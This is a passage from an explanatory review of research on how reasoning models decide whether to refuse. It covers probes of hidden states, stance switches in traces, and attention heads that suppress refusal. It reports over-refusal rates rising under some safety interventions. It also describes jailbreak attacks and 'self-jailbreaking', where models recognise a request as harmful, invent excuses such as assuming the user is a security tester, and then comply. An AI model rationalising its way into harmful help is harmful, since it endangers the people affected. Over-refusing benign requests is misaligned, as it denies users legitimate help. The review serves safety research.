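An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that position matters a good deal. They gave the same two distilled models short safety-related openings of one to eight tokens, quite unlike the "Okay" these models nearly always write. On the StrongREJECT requests, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to between 3.5% and 10.5% for the Llama model, depending on the opening, and from 49.2% to between 15.7% and 27.8% for the Qwen model. A single token worked about as well as the full phrase. The effect was also irregular. In the Qwen model, going from four tokens to five lowered the rate from 27.8% to 15.7%, which again suggests that the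 models are sensitive to the exact wording.

These openings seem to have made the models more likely to refuse in general. They did not make the models better at identifying which requests to refuse. With the eight-token phrase, the over-refusal rate on a separate benchmark rose from 5.2% to 22.4% for the Llama model and from 13.2% to 38.0% for the Qwen model.

### How much is open after a fifth of the trace

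Ri and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They did not look for prompts with variable outcomes. For each of their harmful and benign prompts, they generated eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If *q* is the share of those eight responses that refuse, then

continuation variance = average over prefixes of 4*q*(1 − *q*)

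As before, the score is 1 when responses split evenly between refusing and complying, and 0 when they all refuse or all comply. If nine responses in ten refuse, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

With only eight responses, even a perfectly undecided model would score less than 1 on average, because eight tosses of a fair coin come out exactly four and four only 27% of the time. For a true refusal probability *p* and *n* responses, the expected value is

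4*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*n*)

The last factor appears because the measured share *q* varies around *p* from sample to sample, which reduces the result by the sampling variance, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a fair coin and eight responses, this gives 1 × 7/8 = 0.875, which Ri and colleagues use as their reference line.

All four models were far below it. Their average continuation variance was under 0.2 when the prefix was 20% of the trace, and it fell further with longer prefixes. Even if only one of a prefix's eight responses differs from the rest, the variance is about 0.44, so an average below 0.2 means that more than half of the prefixes produced eight identical outcomes.

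This is good evidence that the responses agree with one another after a fifth of the trace, but weaker evidence that the outcome is final by then. If all eight responses complied at 20% and all eight refused at 100%, the continuation variance would be 0 at both points even though the outcome had reversed. Ri and colleagues also describe sampling "final responses" from each prefix, which suggests that the model answered without any further thinking. If so, the test has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in immediate answers, because it misses any later sentence the model would have written that would have changed the result. Ri and colleagues test later changes of stance separately.

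### Whether the two studies disagree

One study concludes that the reasoning trace causally influences refusal, and the other that thinking is closer to completing a prefix than to revising a decision. Differences in what each measure can detect explain most of the apparent conflict.

Suppose a model writes eight traces for a blatantly criminal request and eight for a borderline one. All the traces for the criminal request lead to refusal. For the borderline request, four lead to refusal and four to compliance, and the outcome of each is fixed within its first fifth. The continuation variance at 20% is 0 for both requests, because all continuations of any given prefix have the same outcome. The pooled spread that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured would be 0 for the criminal request and 0.5 for the borderline one. A low continuation variance could therefore mean that the prompt determined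 the outcome, as in the criminal case, or that the opening of the trace did, as in the borderline case.

Comparing the result with the same measure before any thinking would help to separate these possibilities. The shortest prefix for which Ri and colleagues report continuation variance is 20%, and a coin toss is a very weak baseline. Figures from Yamaguchi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the value before thinking. For scores between 0 and 1, four times the variance cannot exceed twice the standard deviation. GPT-OSS-20B's responses to a prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.045, so its continuation variance on those prompts before any thinking would be at most about 0.09. For Qwen3-8B the limit is about 0.21. Both models would therefore be under 0.2, or very close to it, before writing anything.

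The estimate doesn't transfer exactly, because Ri and colleagues chose harder prompts and sampled GPT-OSS-20B at a temperature of 1.0, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used 0.6. A higher temperature makes the choice of each word more random, so both differences probably increased the variation. Still, for these two models, much of the stability at 20% probably comes from prompts that had only one likely outcome from the start, which would also fit the success of the first-token probe.

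It also explains how GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes can be stable in one study and develop gradually in the other. If a tenth of its prompts were still evenly split after 20% of the trace and the rest were settled, the continuation variance would be about 0.1. The average variance over thousands of prompts can therefore be very low even when the model is undecided on nearly all of the contested ones.

The limits for the two DeepSeek-distilled models are much higher, at 0.42 and 0.46, so the opening could matter more. The same figures show that variation is common in these models. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so an average of 0.212 means that at least 42% of the prompts produced some variation in the distilled Llama model. For GPT-OSS-20B the minimum is 9%. Part of this variation is in how useful the answers were, not in whether the model refused. Ri and colleagues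 report continuation variance only for their four main models, which don't include either distilled model, so we can't make a direct comparison for the models in which the first sentence seems to matter most.

### Distillation, size and the choice of prompts

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason for the difference between the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B. Reinforcement learning can strengthen later reasoning steps that improve the result, whereas the imitation used in distillation could produce text that looks like deliberation but has less effect on the answer. If so, this is a problem for safety research, which relies heavily on small distilled models because they are open and cheap to run.

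The researchers also point out that one model has 8 billion parameters and the other 20 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

Safety training, rather than distillation, could also explain the difference between the two models. Only GPT-OSS-20B went through deliberative alignment, and one would expect a model that learned to consult a policy step by step to decide gradually, whatever its size and whether or not it learned from another model's traces. Qwen3-8B could help separate these explanations, because it is distilled and about as large as the Llama model but had a different teacher. But the published sentence-by-sentence examples cover only the Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B.

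The choice of prompts further complicates the comparison. Selecting prompts with variable outcomes is reasonable, because a prompt that always ends in refusal has no turning point to find. Bogdan and colleagues likewise kept only 10 of 1,000 mathematics problems, all of which their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and Macar and colleagues write that their approach "hinges on variability". But while results from such prompts show where a decision forms when the outcome could go either way, they don't show how often that happens. The 32 prompts in the refusal experiment are less than 2% of the collection.

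The selection process also gave the two models different prompts. The examples for the Llama model include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic, which most people would expect a model to refuse. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a question about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm and a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. These requests are borderline, and a careful person might also need several steps to decide whether to answer them. GPT-OSS-20B may therefore settle on an outcome more gradually because its contested prompts are harder to judge, rather than because it reasons differently. Running both models on the same borderline prompts would test this. Adding a distilled model of about 20 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning would separate the effects of size from those of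 training.

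## Whether further thinking changes the decision

In the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, the outcome for most prompts barely varied once the first fifth of the trace was fixed. Later thinking could still matter for the other prompts, and even rare changes would be valuable if most corrected mistakes. In their tests, thinking changed some decisions but made none of the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers at OpenAI found that longer thinking often protected other models against attacks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the OpenAI tests did not involve refusal and none measured over-refusal.

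### Thinking on and off

Ri and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. For each setting, they labelled a prompt as refused if more than 16 of the 32 responses were refusals, then checked whether the two labels differed.

Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept their label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, thinking tended to make the models comply more, which reduced over-refusal but raised attack success. Thinking had the opposite effect in GPT-OSS-20B, and no model improved on both measures.

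Thinking still has a substantial effect, changing the decision on up to 30% of prompts (750 out of 2,500, for example). But it mostly seems to make a model more or less likely to comply in general, perhaps because some models generate reasons to comply as they think.

Majority labels are also a crude measure. If a prompt has a 50% chance of refusal in both settings, its two labels will differ about half the time by luck, while a prompt whose refusal rate rises from 10% to 45% keeps its label despite the large change. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted every change in the refusal rate, however small, and measured the average size of the changes. The conclusion largely held, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

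Skipping the trace may also put a model in an unfamiliar state. If the model was trained to think before every answer, its answers without thinking may be a poor guide to what it was inclined to do before it started thinking.

The researchers also varied the length of the thinking by cutting some traces short and extending others, blocking the end-of-thinking marker so that the model had to keep writing. In most models, compliance tended to rise with the amount of thinking, on both harmful and benign prompts. GPT-OSS-20B was again the exception, and its compliance tended to fall. Forcing a model past its natural stopping point made little further difference.

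The forced extension is a fairly weak test of whether more careful thinking would help. A model about to end its trace has probably already reached a conclusion, and blocking the end marker adds no reason to change it.

### Switches of stance within a trace

Some traces look as if the model is weighing the request, because they alternate between objections and reasons to help. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes in the text affect the response.

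The study sampled 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts and generated four traces for each, giving 2,000 traces per model. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral, and each sentence received the majority label. A switch occurs when the stance changes from refusal to compliance or the reverse.

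For each switch, the researchers cut the trace in two places: after the last sentence with the old stance, and after the last sentence with the new one. They generated 100 final responses from each cut and compared the refusal rates:

shift = *s* × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

Here *s* is +1 for a switch toward refusal and −1 for a switch toward compliance. A positive shift therefore means the responses moved toward the new stance.

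They then classified each switch in two ways. It was "locked" if the refusal rate before it was already at most 5% or at least 95%. It was "meaningful" if the refusal rate changed by a statistically significant amount, and "performative" if it did not. The request to unlock a sleeping brother's phone can illustrate the possible combinations, again with made-up numbers:

| Switch in the trace | Refusals before, out of 100 | Refusals after, out of 100 | Shift | Classification |
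|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then supposes that the brother may have agreed | 98 | 97 | +0.01 | Locked, performative |
| Starts planning an answer, then mentions privacy | 45 | 53 | +0.08 | Not locked, performative |
| Starts planning an answer, then concludes that he hasn't consented | 45 | 85 | +0.40 | Not locked, meaningful |
| Starts planning an answer, then considers why he has to be asleep | 3 | 40 | +0.37 | Locked, meaningful |

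Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch in stance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches were performative, and about three quarters happened when the outcome was already locked. Of the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the responses toward the new stance.

"Locked" describes the outcome before the switch, so a locked outcome can still change afterward. In GPT-OSS-20B, about 29% of switches were meaningful, but at most about 27% of switches started from an unlocked outcome. At least a few meaningful switches must therefore have shifted a locked outcome, although the shifts may have been small.

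### How much the analysis could miss

A performative switch may still have had an effect too small to detect with 100 responses on each side. Ri and colleagues do not name the test they used for individual switches, but with a standard comparison of two proportions at the 5% level, a refusal rate near one half has to change by about 14 percentage points to count as significant. That test would detect a true change of 20 points about 80% of the time, but a true change of 10 points less than a third of the time. The second switch in the table could therefore have had a real effect.

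Smaller changes are detectable near the extremes, where going from no refusals to six out of 100 would be enough. About three quarters of the switches started near an extreme, so low sensitivity is mainly a problem for the remaining quarter.

The opposite error, counting chance differences as meaningful, also seems limited. Chance differences should go against the stated direction about half the time. At most 13% of any model's switches counted as meaningful went the wrong way, so at most about 26% could have been noise.

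Errors in the stance labels are harder to rule out. If the three annotators mislabel one sentence in the middle of a long objection as leaning toward compliance, they create two false switches, one into that sentence and one out of it. Neither is likely to affect the response, so both will probably count as performative. All three annotators agreed on 64.4% of sentences. Their overall Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64. The breakdown by model is suggestive:

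| Model | Switches per trace | Meaningful switches per trace | Performative share | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 92% | 0.57 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 87% | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 79% | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 72% | 0.71 |

The very high shares of performative switches in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think may partly reflect labelling errors. The performative share was larger in models whose traces the annotators agreed about less. The number of meaningful switches per trace also varies only about twofold across the models, while the total varies more than fourfold. However, four models are too few to establish a cause, and traces that really waver would also be harder to label.

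The analysis also leaves out a common way of reaching a decision. GPT-OSS-20B often starts a trace neutrally, compares the request with a policy and then concludes that it should refuse. Such a trace contains no switch, because it never leaned toward compliance. Its first conclusion might greatly change the outcome, but the researchers would not have counted it. They also based the refusal rates on immediate answers, so the rates can miss delayed effects.

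So most visible changes of stance in these models probably have little effect on the response. The evidence that later thinking in general has little effect is much weaker.

### Longer thinking as a defence

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, got a more encouraging result with two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They measured how often attacks succeeded when they requested different amounts of reasoning effort. The models had no special training against the attacks.

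Many of the tasks did not involve refusal. In some, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring inserted text meant to change its answer. In others, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions. With enough thinking, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero in most of these settings. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because the model needed some thinking to follow the attacker's instructions at all. The eventual fall can't come from extra caution, because the attacker's goal was a specific wrong output and the rules were clear.

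Two other tests are closer to ordinary refusals. In one, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses to simulate an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best. By this measure, safety rose almost steadily with more thinking.

In the other, 40 human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8.

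The researchers then tried each successful prompt on the other levels. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Some of this gap may come from the design, because the lowest level was tested with prompts that had worked on a model thinking for longer, and the highest with prompts that had worked only on a model thinking for less time. This problem does not affect the count of attempts.

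More thinking did not help against some attacks. When an automated attacker could reword the harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Extra thinking also gave no clear protection against past-tense requests that came with many examples of compliance. These succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. Attackers who could adjust the model's numerical inputs directly, with no limit on their size, could reach a success rate of nearly 100%.

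Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failures on reworded requests to ambiguity. Once the new wording removes the harmful purpose, an answer may no longer break the model's policy, but the grader still judges it against the original request. If so, some attacks counted as successes produced acceptable answers to different questions. The attacks on harmful requests would also be a poor test of whether longer thinking improves a model's judgment, because the right decision was often unclear.

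None of the study's tasks measured refusals of harmless requests, so the published results can't rule out that the o1 models' greater resistance to StrongREJECT requests came with more over-refusal. When GPT-OSS-20B thought for longer, it resisted more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones.

Training may explain some of the remaining difference. Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra thinking helps a model apply safety rules to unfamiliar cases, but only if the model already knows the rules. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B became more resistant to harmful requests with thinking, and its developer had trained it to recall written rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly claims that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain the pattern. It also reports that the benefit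 found in the o1 study fades when attackers can use images or the model's gradients, which show how to change an input most effectively. It proposes training models on some attacks first, so that later attacks look more familiar.

The way researchers lengthen the thinking may also matter. The o1 models were asked for more effort, which is a normal way to use them, while the models in the forced-thinking test could not stop when they otherwise would have. But this can't be the whole explanation. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including Qwen3 and Phi models, can also become more robust when a simple method controls how long they think. Ri and colleagues found that thinking made models from the same two families more compliant. Robustness is broader than refusal, so the two studies may be measuring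 different behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also found that the benefit reverses if an attacker can see the reasoning. A longer trace presumably gives the model more chances to write something harmful, even if the final response is a refusal.

Developers could directly test how thinking affects refusals in their current models, but Anthropic's recent system cards don't report results with and without thinking separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 pools them for models that offer both settings, and Fable 5.1 itself runs only with thinking. Anthropic also averages the two settings when it reports how often Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious computer tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.5 provides a small hint of an effect, since it refused benign requests more often with extended thinking, although its overall rate was only 0.23%. Such low rates also show how much these tests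 differ from the ones Ri and colleagues used. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests on Anthropic's standard test, so further thinking could not reduce its over-refusal there.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Research on ordinary questions suggests that the value of thinking depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, comparing probes on the models' hidden states with answers forced early in the trace and with a monitor that read the text. On easy questions from MMLU, which relies largely on recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. The models had become confident in an answer but kept writing as though they were still working it out. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that need several steps, the thinking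 looked much more like real problem solving.

Stopping early shows the same difference. Ending the thinking once a probe indicated that the model had settled on an answer removed up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy stayed similar on both.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of five smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models before any reasoning had begun. The probes predicted answers almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social situations, with AUROCs of at least 0.988, but less well on logical deduction, where AUROCs ranged from 0.688 to 0.878. Logical deduction was also the task on which the models did worst without written reasoning and gained most from it, as one would expect if they had to work out those answers while writing.

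Difficulty also depends on the model. On logical deduction, the AUROC was 0.688 for the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 0.878 for the one with 9 billion. The larger model may have worked out more of the answer before it started writing.

Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected a large change in the model's expected answer. This can be consistent with Ri and colleagues' finding that most switches of stance are performative. Ri and colleagues tested whether each switch altered the outcome, whereas Boppana and colleagues looked only at whether such moments occurred in the same responses as large changes. Backtracking could reflect uncertainty without itself changing the answer.

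### Whether borderline requests are like hard questions

Ri and colleagues chose prompts that were meant to be difficult, but on average they were unlike hard science or logic questions. The first hidden state predicted most outcomes, and thinking did not improve the decisions overall. A request can be difficult because the model is confidently wrong about it, in which case the outcome is easy to predict from the start.

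The averages may hide a smaller group of prompts that do behave like hard questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with variable outcomes and found that GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on them changed gradually over the trace, much as one would expect if the model were working toward an answer. But they did not test whether the later thinking improved the decisions.

Ri and colleagues could extend their experiments to check this. They already have 32 responses to each prompt generated without thinking, so they could sort the prompts by how evenly those responses split between refusing and complying. If borderline requests are like hard questions, the first-token probe should do worse on the evenly split prompts, and thinking should correct more mistakes there. To avoid counting chance flips as corrections, they would need to use one set of responses to sort the prompts and another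 to measure the change.

The comparison with hard questions probably fits some borderline requests better than others. A model may need several steps to understand a jailbreak that hides a harmful goal inside a story, and taking those steps may lead to a better decision. But even then thinking may not help, since most of the harmful prompts in Ri and colleagues' study were jailbreaks and thinking made three of the four models more likely to comply.

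Other requests are borderline because necessary information is missing, so the model can't derive the answer from what it has been given, as it could in a hard logic problem. If someone asks how to unlock her brother's phone and doesn't say whether he has agreed, the model can't find out by thinking for longer. It can only make an assumption, ask her, or refuse.

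## How models that recognise harm end up complying

Even when a request is plainly criminal, some reasoning models note in the trace that it is harmful, assume the user has a good reason for it, and answer. Other models show a strong internal signal of refusal through most of the trace, but it drops sharply just before the response. In both cases a refusal seems to form and then disappear, which is hard to reconcile with the outcome being decided in the trace's opening sentences, although it isn't clear that these models were ever going to refuse.

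### Excuses without an attacker

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests. Afterwards, they complied with 60% to 95%, even though the requests were direct and used no jailbreak. One request was for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model s1.1-7B assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. In other traces, models treated the request as fictional or educational, or speculated about legal exceptions.

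Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for cases where a model rationalises helping with a request it has understood to be harmful. They had GPT-5 mark each sentence in which a model did this. Compared with their own labels for 250 traces, GPT-5 identified the traces containing such rationalisations with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. Depending on the model, rationalisations preceded 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers.

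The compliance rates look high partly because the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low. GPT-5 graded answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Yang and colleagues, who used a safety classifier, measured rates below 50% for the two small distilled models on the same requests. Yong and Bach fixed the length of the models' thinking at 500 tokens, which may have affected the answers.

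The excuses s1.1 makes do not seem to come directly from its training data, which contains none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". This is less certain for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose much larger training set may have included similar reasoning.

More than 85% of the traces with excuses also correctly describe the request as harmful or illegal. This is partly true by definition, because the instructions to GPT-5 required the reasoning model to have understood the harm. When asked to classify the requests in a separate test, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The traces are better evidence, and they show models stating that a request is harmful and then helping with it.

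### How often recognition fails to stop an answer

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same pattern in general-purpose reasoning models, including the full DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. They divided each trace into three stages, in which the model recognises the risk, analyses it and chooses a response. A guard model assessed the safety of the responses to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, and another language model judged whether the first stage had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the harm before answering. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

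These shares are higher than the 20% to 60% in the other study, probably because the definition is broader. Mao and colleagues appear to count nearly every unsafe response that follows a recognised risk, while Yong and Bach required an explicit excuse. Many WildJailbreak prompts also include a cover story, so the model may have accepted the attacker's excuse instead of inventing its own. The result is good evidence that models often comply after recognising harm, but weaker evidence that they come up with their own justifications for doing so.

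Mao and colleagues also sorted the cases by type. In 37% to 41%, depending on the model, the trace reinterpreted the request as benign. In 57% to 59%, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make answering acceptable. The few remaining cases involved faulty logic. A model that answers with a warning may still classify the request as harmful but fail to treat the harm as a reason to refuse, which is a different problem from reinterpreting the request as benign.

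Both studies start with unsafe answers and look back at the reasoning that preceded them. This makes it hard to tell how much an excuse raises the chance of an unsafe answer, because a model might write similar excuses before many of its refusals. The *HarmThoughts* dataset (2026) has the same limitation because it includes only traces already classified as harmful or partly harmful. It labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by whether each moves toward or away from harmful compliance.

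### Whether the excuses matter

Yong and Bach looked for the cause in the hidden states of s1.1-7B. They used contrasting system prompts to find one direction associated with complying and another associated with perceiving a request as harmful. On the StrongREJECT requests, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score at the last token of the prompt, while the chat model it came from had a strongly negative one. Much of the shift toward compliance was therefore present before the model wrote any excuse.

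The excuses then moved the hidden states further. In 102 hand-labelled cases, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The researchers then regenerated each excuse from the same point in its trace until GPT-5 no longer classified the sentence as an excuse. These replacements changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Because the preceding text was identical, the difference must come from the sentence itself.

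This is a well-controlled test of how an excuse affects the hidden states, but it doesn't measure the effect on the response. To measure that, the researchers would need to resample the ending after each version of the sentence and compare the refusal rates. The effect might be small, since most of the changes of stance that Ri and colleagues tested in other models made no detectable difference to the response.

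When Yong and Bach steered s1.1-7B by adding the perceived-harmfulness direction just after an excuse in its reasoning, the model refused more often, and stronger steering produced more refusals. A compliant trace can therefore still end in refusal, though the same steering would probably also increase over-refusal.

They proposed adding a little safety reasoning to the original training. They retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 traces that compare requests with written safety policies. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the mathematics and science tests. On WildJailbreak it fell from 90.7% to 19.7%, and training with all 1,000 examples worked about as well as training with 50.

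The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers, so an excuse alone isn't enough to produce compliance. The model's compliance score at the end of the prompt had also fallen. The simplest explanation is that training on mathematics had made the model more willing to comply in general, and that an excuse has much less influence without this willingness. The excuse may sometimes only justify an answer that was already likely.

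Mao and colleagues instead correct the model's own traces and train it on the results. Their method, Chain-of-Guardrail, either keeps the recognition of risk and rewrites everything after it, or keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check at the end. For Qwen3-32B, rewriting reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%, and the self-check reduced it to 8.8%. Average scores on four reasoning benchmarks fell only slightly, from 85.8 to 84.9 and 83.6 respectively.

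In the second version, the model trains only on the self-check and the response, so that it doesn't learn to reproduce the flawed reasoning. When Qwen3-8B also trained on the flawed reasoning, its attack success rate was 22.4% instead of 8.0%.

Neither group's main results include an over-refusal rate, so some of the improvement may come from extra caution. Ri and colleagues found that STAR-1 training raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 45.5%.

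### A refusal signal that falls at the end

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for the lost refusal. They trained it on final-layer hidden states at the last token of the end-of-thinking template, the fixed tokens that close the trace. The refusal examples came from harmful AdvBench requests where the answer began with a phrase like "I'm sorry", and the non-refusal examples came from harmless conversations in the UltraChat dataset. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

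The researchers then applied this probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace, and called its output the refusal score. In poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually, levelled off during the thinking and dropped abruptly at the closing tokens. The drop was larger in deeper layers. In better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose at the end.

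The plateau was about as high in the poorly aligned models as in well-aligned models of the same family. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models maintain a strong intention to refuse while thinking, and that something suppresses it at the last moment, a drop they call a refusal cliff.

### What the plateau may be measuring

In the probe's training data, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one. The probe could therefore have separated the two groups by detecting harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse. Training it on harmful requests that the model answered, and harmless ones that it refused, would have required it to distinguish the two. The probe also did well on JailbreakBench, but a detector of harmful subjects would have too, unless the test included harmful requests that the model answered.

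If the probe detected only the subject of the text, its score should not drop, because the subject is the same at the end of the trace as in the middle. But the probe may respond to different things at different positions. It was trained on the closing tokens, just before the model starts its response, and a low score there fits the compliance that follows. Text in the middle of the trace is unlike the probe's training examples, and the hidden states there may mainly reflect what the model is writing about.

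The chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied showed a similar shift over the template tokens, from reflecting harmfulness to reflecting the upcoming behaviour. If the same thing happens at the end of a trace, the score could fall even if the model had never decided to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports a distinction between judging and refusing. It found that the directions for a moral judgment and a refusal decision had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in a Llama model and 0.32 in a Qwen model, both within the range expected by chance. This suggests that a hidden state can reflect one without the other, though it doesn't prove that refusal is independent of moral judgment.

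Measured differently, the drop in refusal appears at the start of the trace rather than the end. Yang and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and applied them to three distilled models of the same families. On harmful requests, the distilled models resembled the chat models while processing the prompt but fell behind at the first generated token. The gap widened much more in the Llama model and the larger Qwen model than in the smaller Qwen model.

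Yin and colleagues also studied all three models. An intention to refuse can't both collapse at the first word and survive until the last, so at least one of the two measures must be measuring something else. The earlier drop may partly reflect the first word itself, because a chat model that will refuse is about to write "I'm sorry", while a distilled model is about to write "Okay" whether or not it will refuse later. The distilled Llama model's score also dropped on harmless requests, as this explanation would predict.

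Researchers could test what the plateau in the probe's score reflects by applying the probe to harmless requests that a model refuses and to passages where the model openly plans a harmful answer. If the score is low for the harmless requests and high for the harmful plans, it tracks whether the subject is harmful.

### How a plateau can coexist with a dip

The plateau seems to conflict with the dip that Ri and colleagues found in the middle of the trace, where eventual refusals and compliances were hardest to tell apart. But the refusal score measures how strongly a trace resembles the probe's examples of refusal, while their measure compares traces that end differently. Suppose that half the traces for a set of harmful requests end in refusal and half in compliance, with these made-up refusal scores:

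| Point in the trace | Traces that end in refusal | Traces that end in compliance | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Closing tokens | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The score plateaus at a high level in the middle of every trace, so the plateau doesn't predict the outcome. At the end, the score drops only in the traces that lead to compliance. The average therefore falls just as the two groups separate, which would fit the recovery that Ri and colleagues saw before the response. They describe the two sets of findings as complementary.

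The measure of separation uses every coordinate of the hidden state, while the refusal score uses a single direction, so the two could also differ for other reasons. Yin and colleagues could check by comparing the plateaus in traces that end in compliance with those in traces that end in refusal. If the plateaus are equally high, a high score mid-trace does little to predict what the model will do.

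### The heads behind the drop

The closing tokens are nearly the same in every trace, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier text. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has many of them. Yin and colleagues isolated what each head added to the hidden state at the drop, with the other heads in its layer set to zero, and passed the result through the probe:

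*s* = *w*·Δ*h* + *b*

Here Δ*h* is the head's contribution, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant. A low *s* means the head pushes the score toward compliance. Only a small fraction of heads did this strongly, and the researchers call them refusal suppression heads. The method captures a head's direct effect on the score but misses any effect it has through later layers.

The researchers then switched off the attention heads with the most negative contributions. Removing about 3% brought attack success below 10%, from between 19.0% and 38.0% for the two small distilled models. If the 3% refers to all heads, that is about 30 of the Llama model's 1,024. The refusal score more than doubled when they removed 10%, but they didn't use that setting to generate answers because switching off too many heads can make the text collapse.

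This is causal evidence that these heads affect compliance, regardless of what the probe measures. It is weaker evidence that the decision changes at the closing tokens, because the method, as Yin and colleagues describe it, scales a head's output at every position and so may also have changed the thinking. They also don't report an over-refusal rate for the altered models. They caution that heads often serve several purposes and that models can partly compensate for missing parts.

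*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also links attention heads to misalignment that appears when training or prompting strengthens certain kinds of reasoning. The paper covers more than refusal, so it isn't clear that the same heads are involved.

### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

Yin and colleagues also used the drop to choose safety training data. For each example they calculated

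misalignment score = *I* − *I*′

where *I* is the highest refusal score during the thinking and *I*′ is the score at the end. They fine-tuned the two distilled models on the examples with the largest differences and compared the results with other ways of selecting from the same 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. The table gives attack success rates:

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, Llama | JailbreakBench, Qwen | WildJailbreak, Llama | WildJailbreak, Qwen |
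|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a guard model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by size of drop | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples are about 1.7% of the data, which matches the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 1.3%, which would be 520 examples, and says that attack success fell below 5%. Neither percentage in the introduction matches these results, so 1.7% is the figure to use for the share of data.

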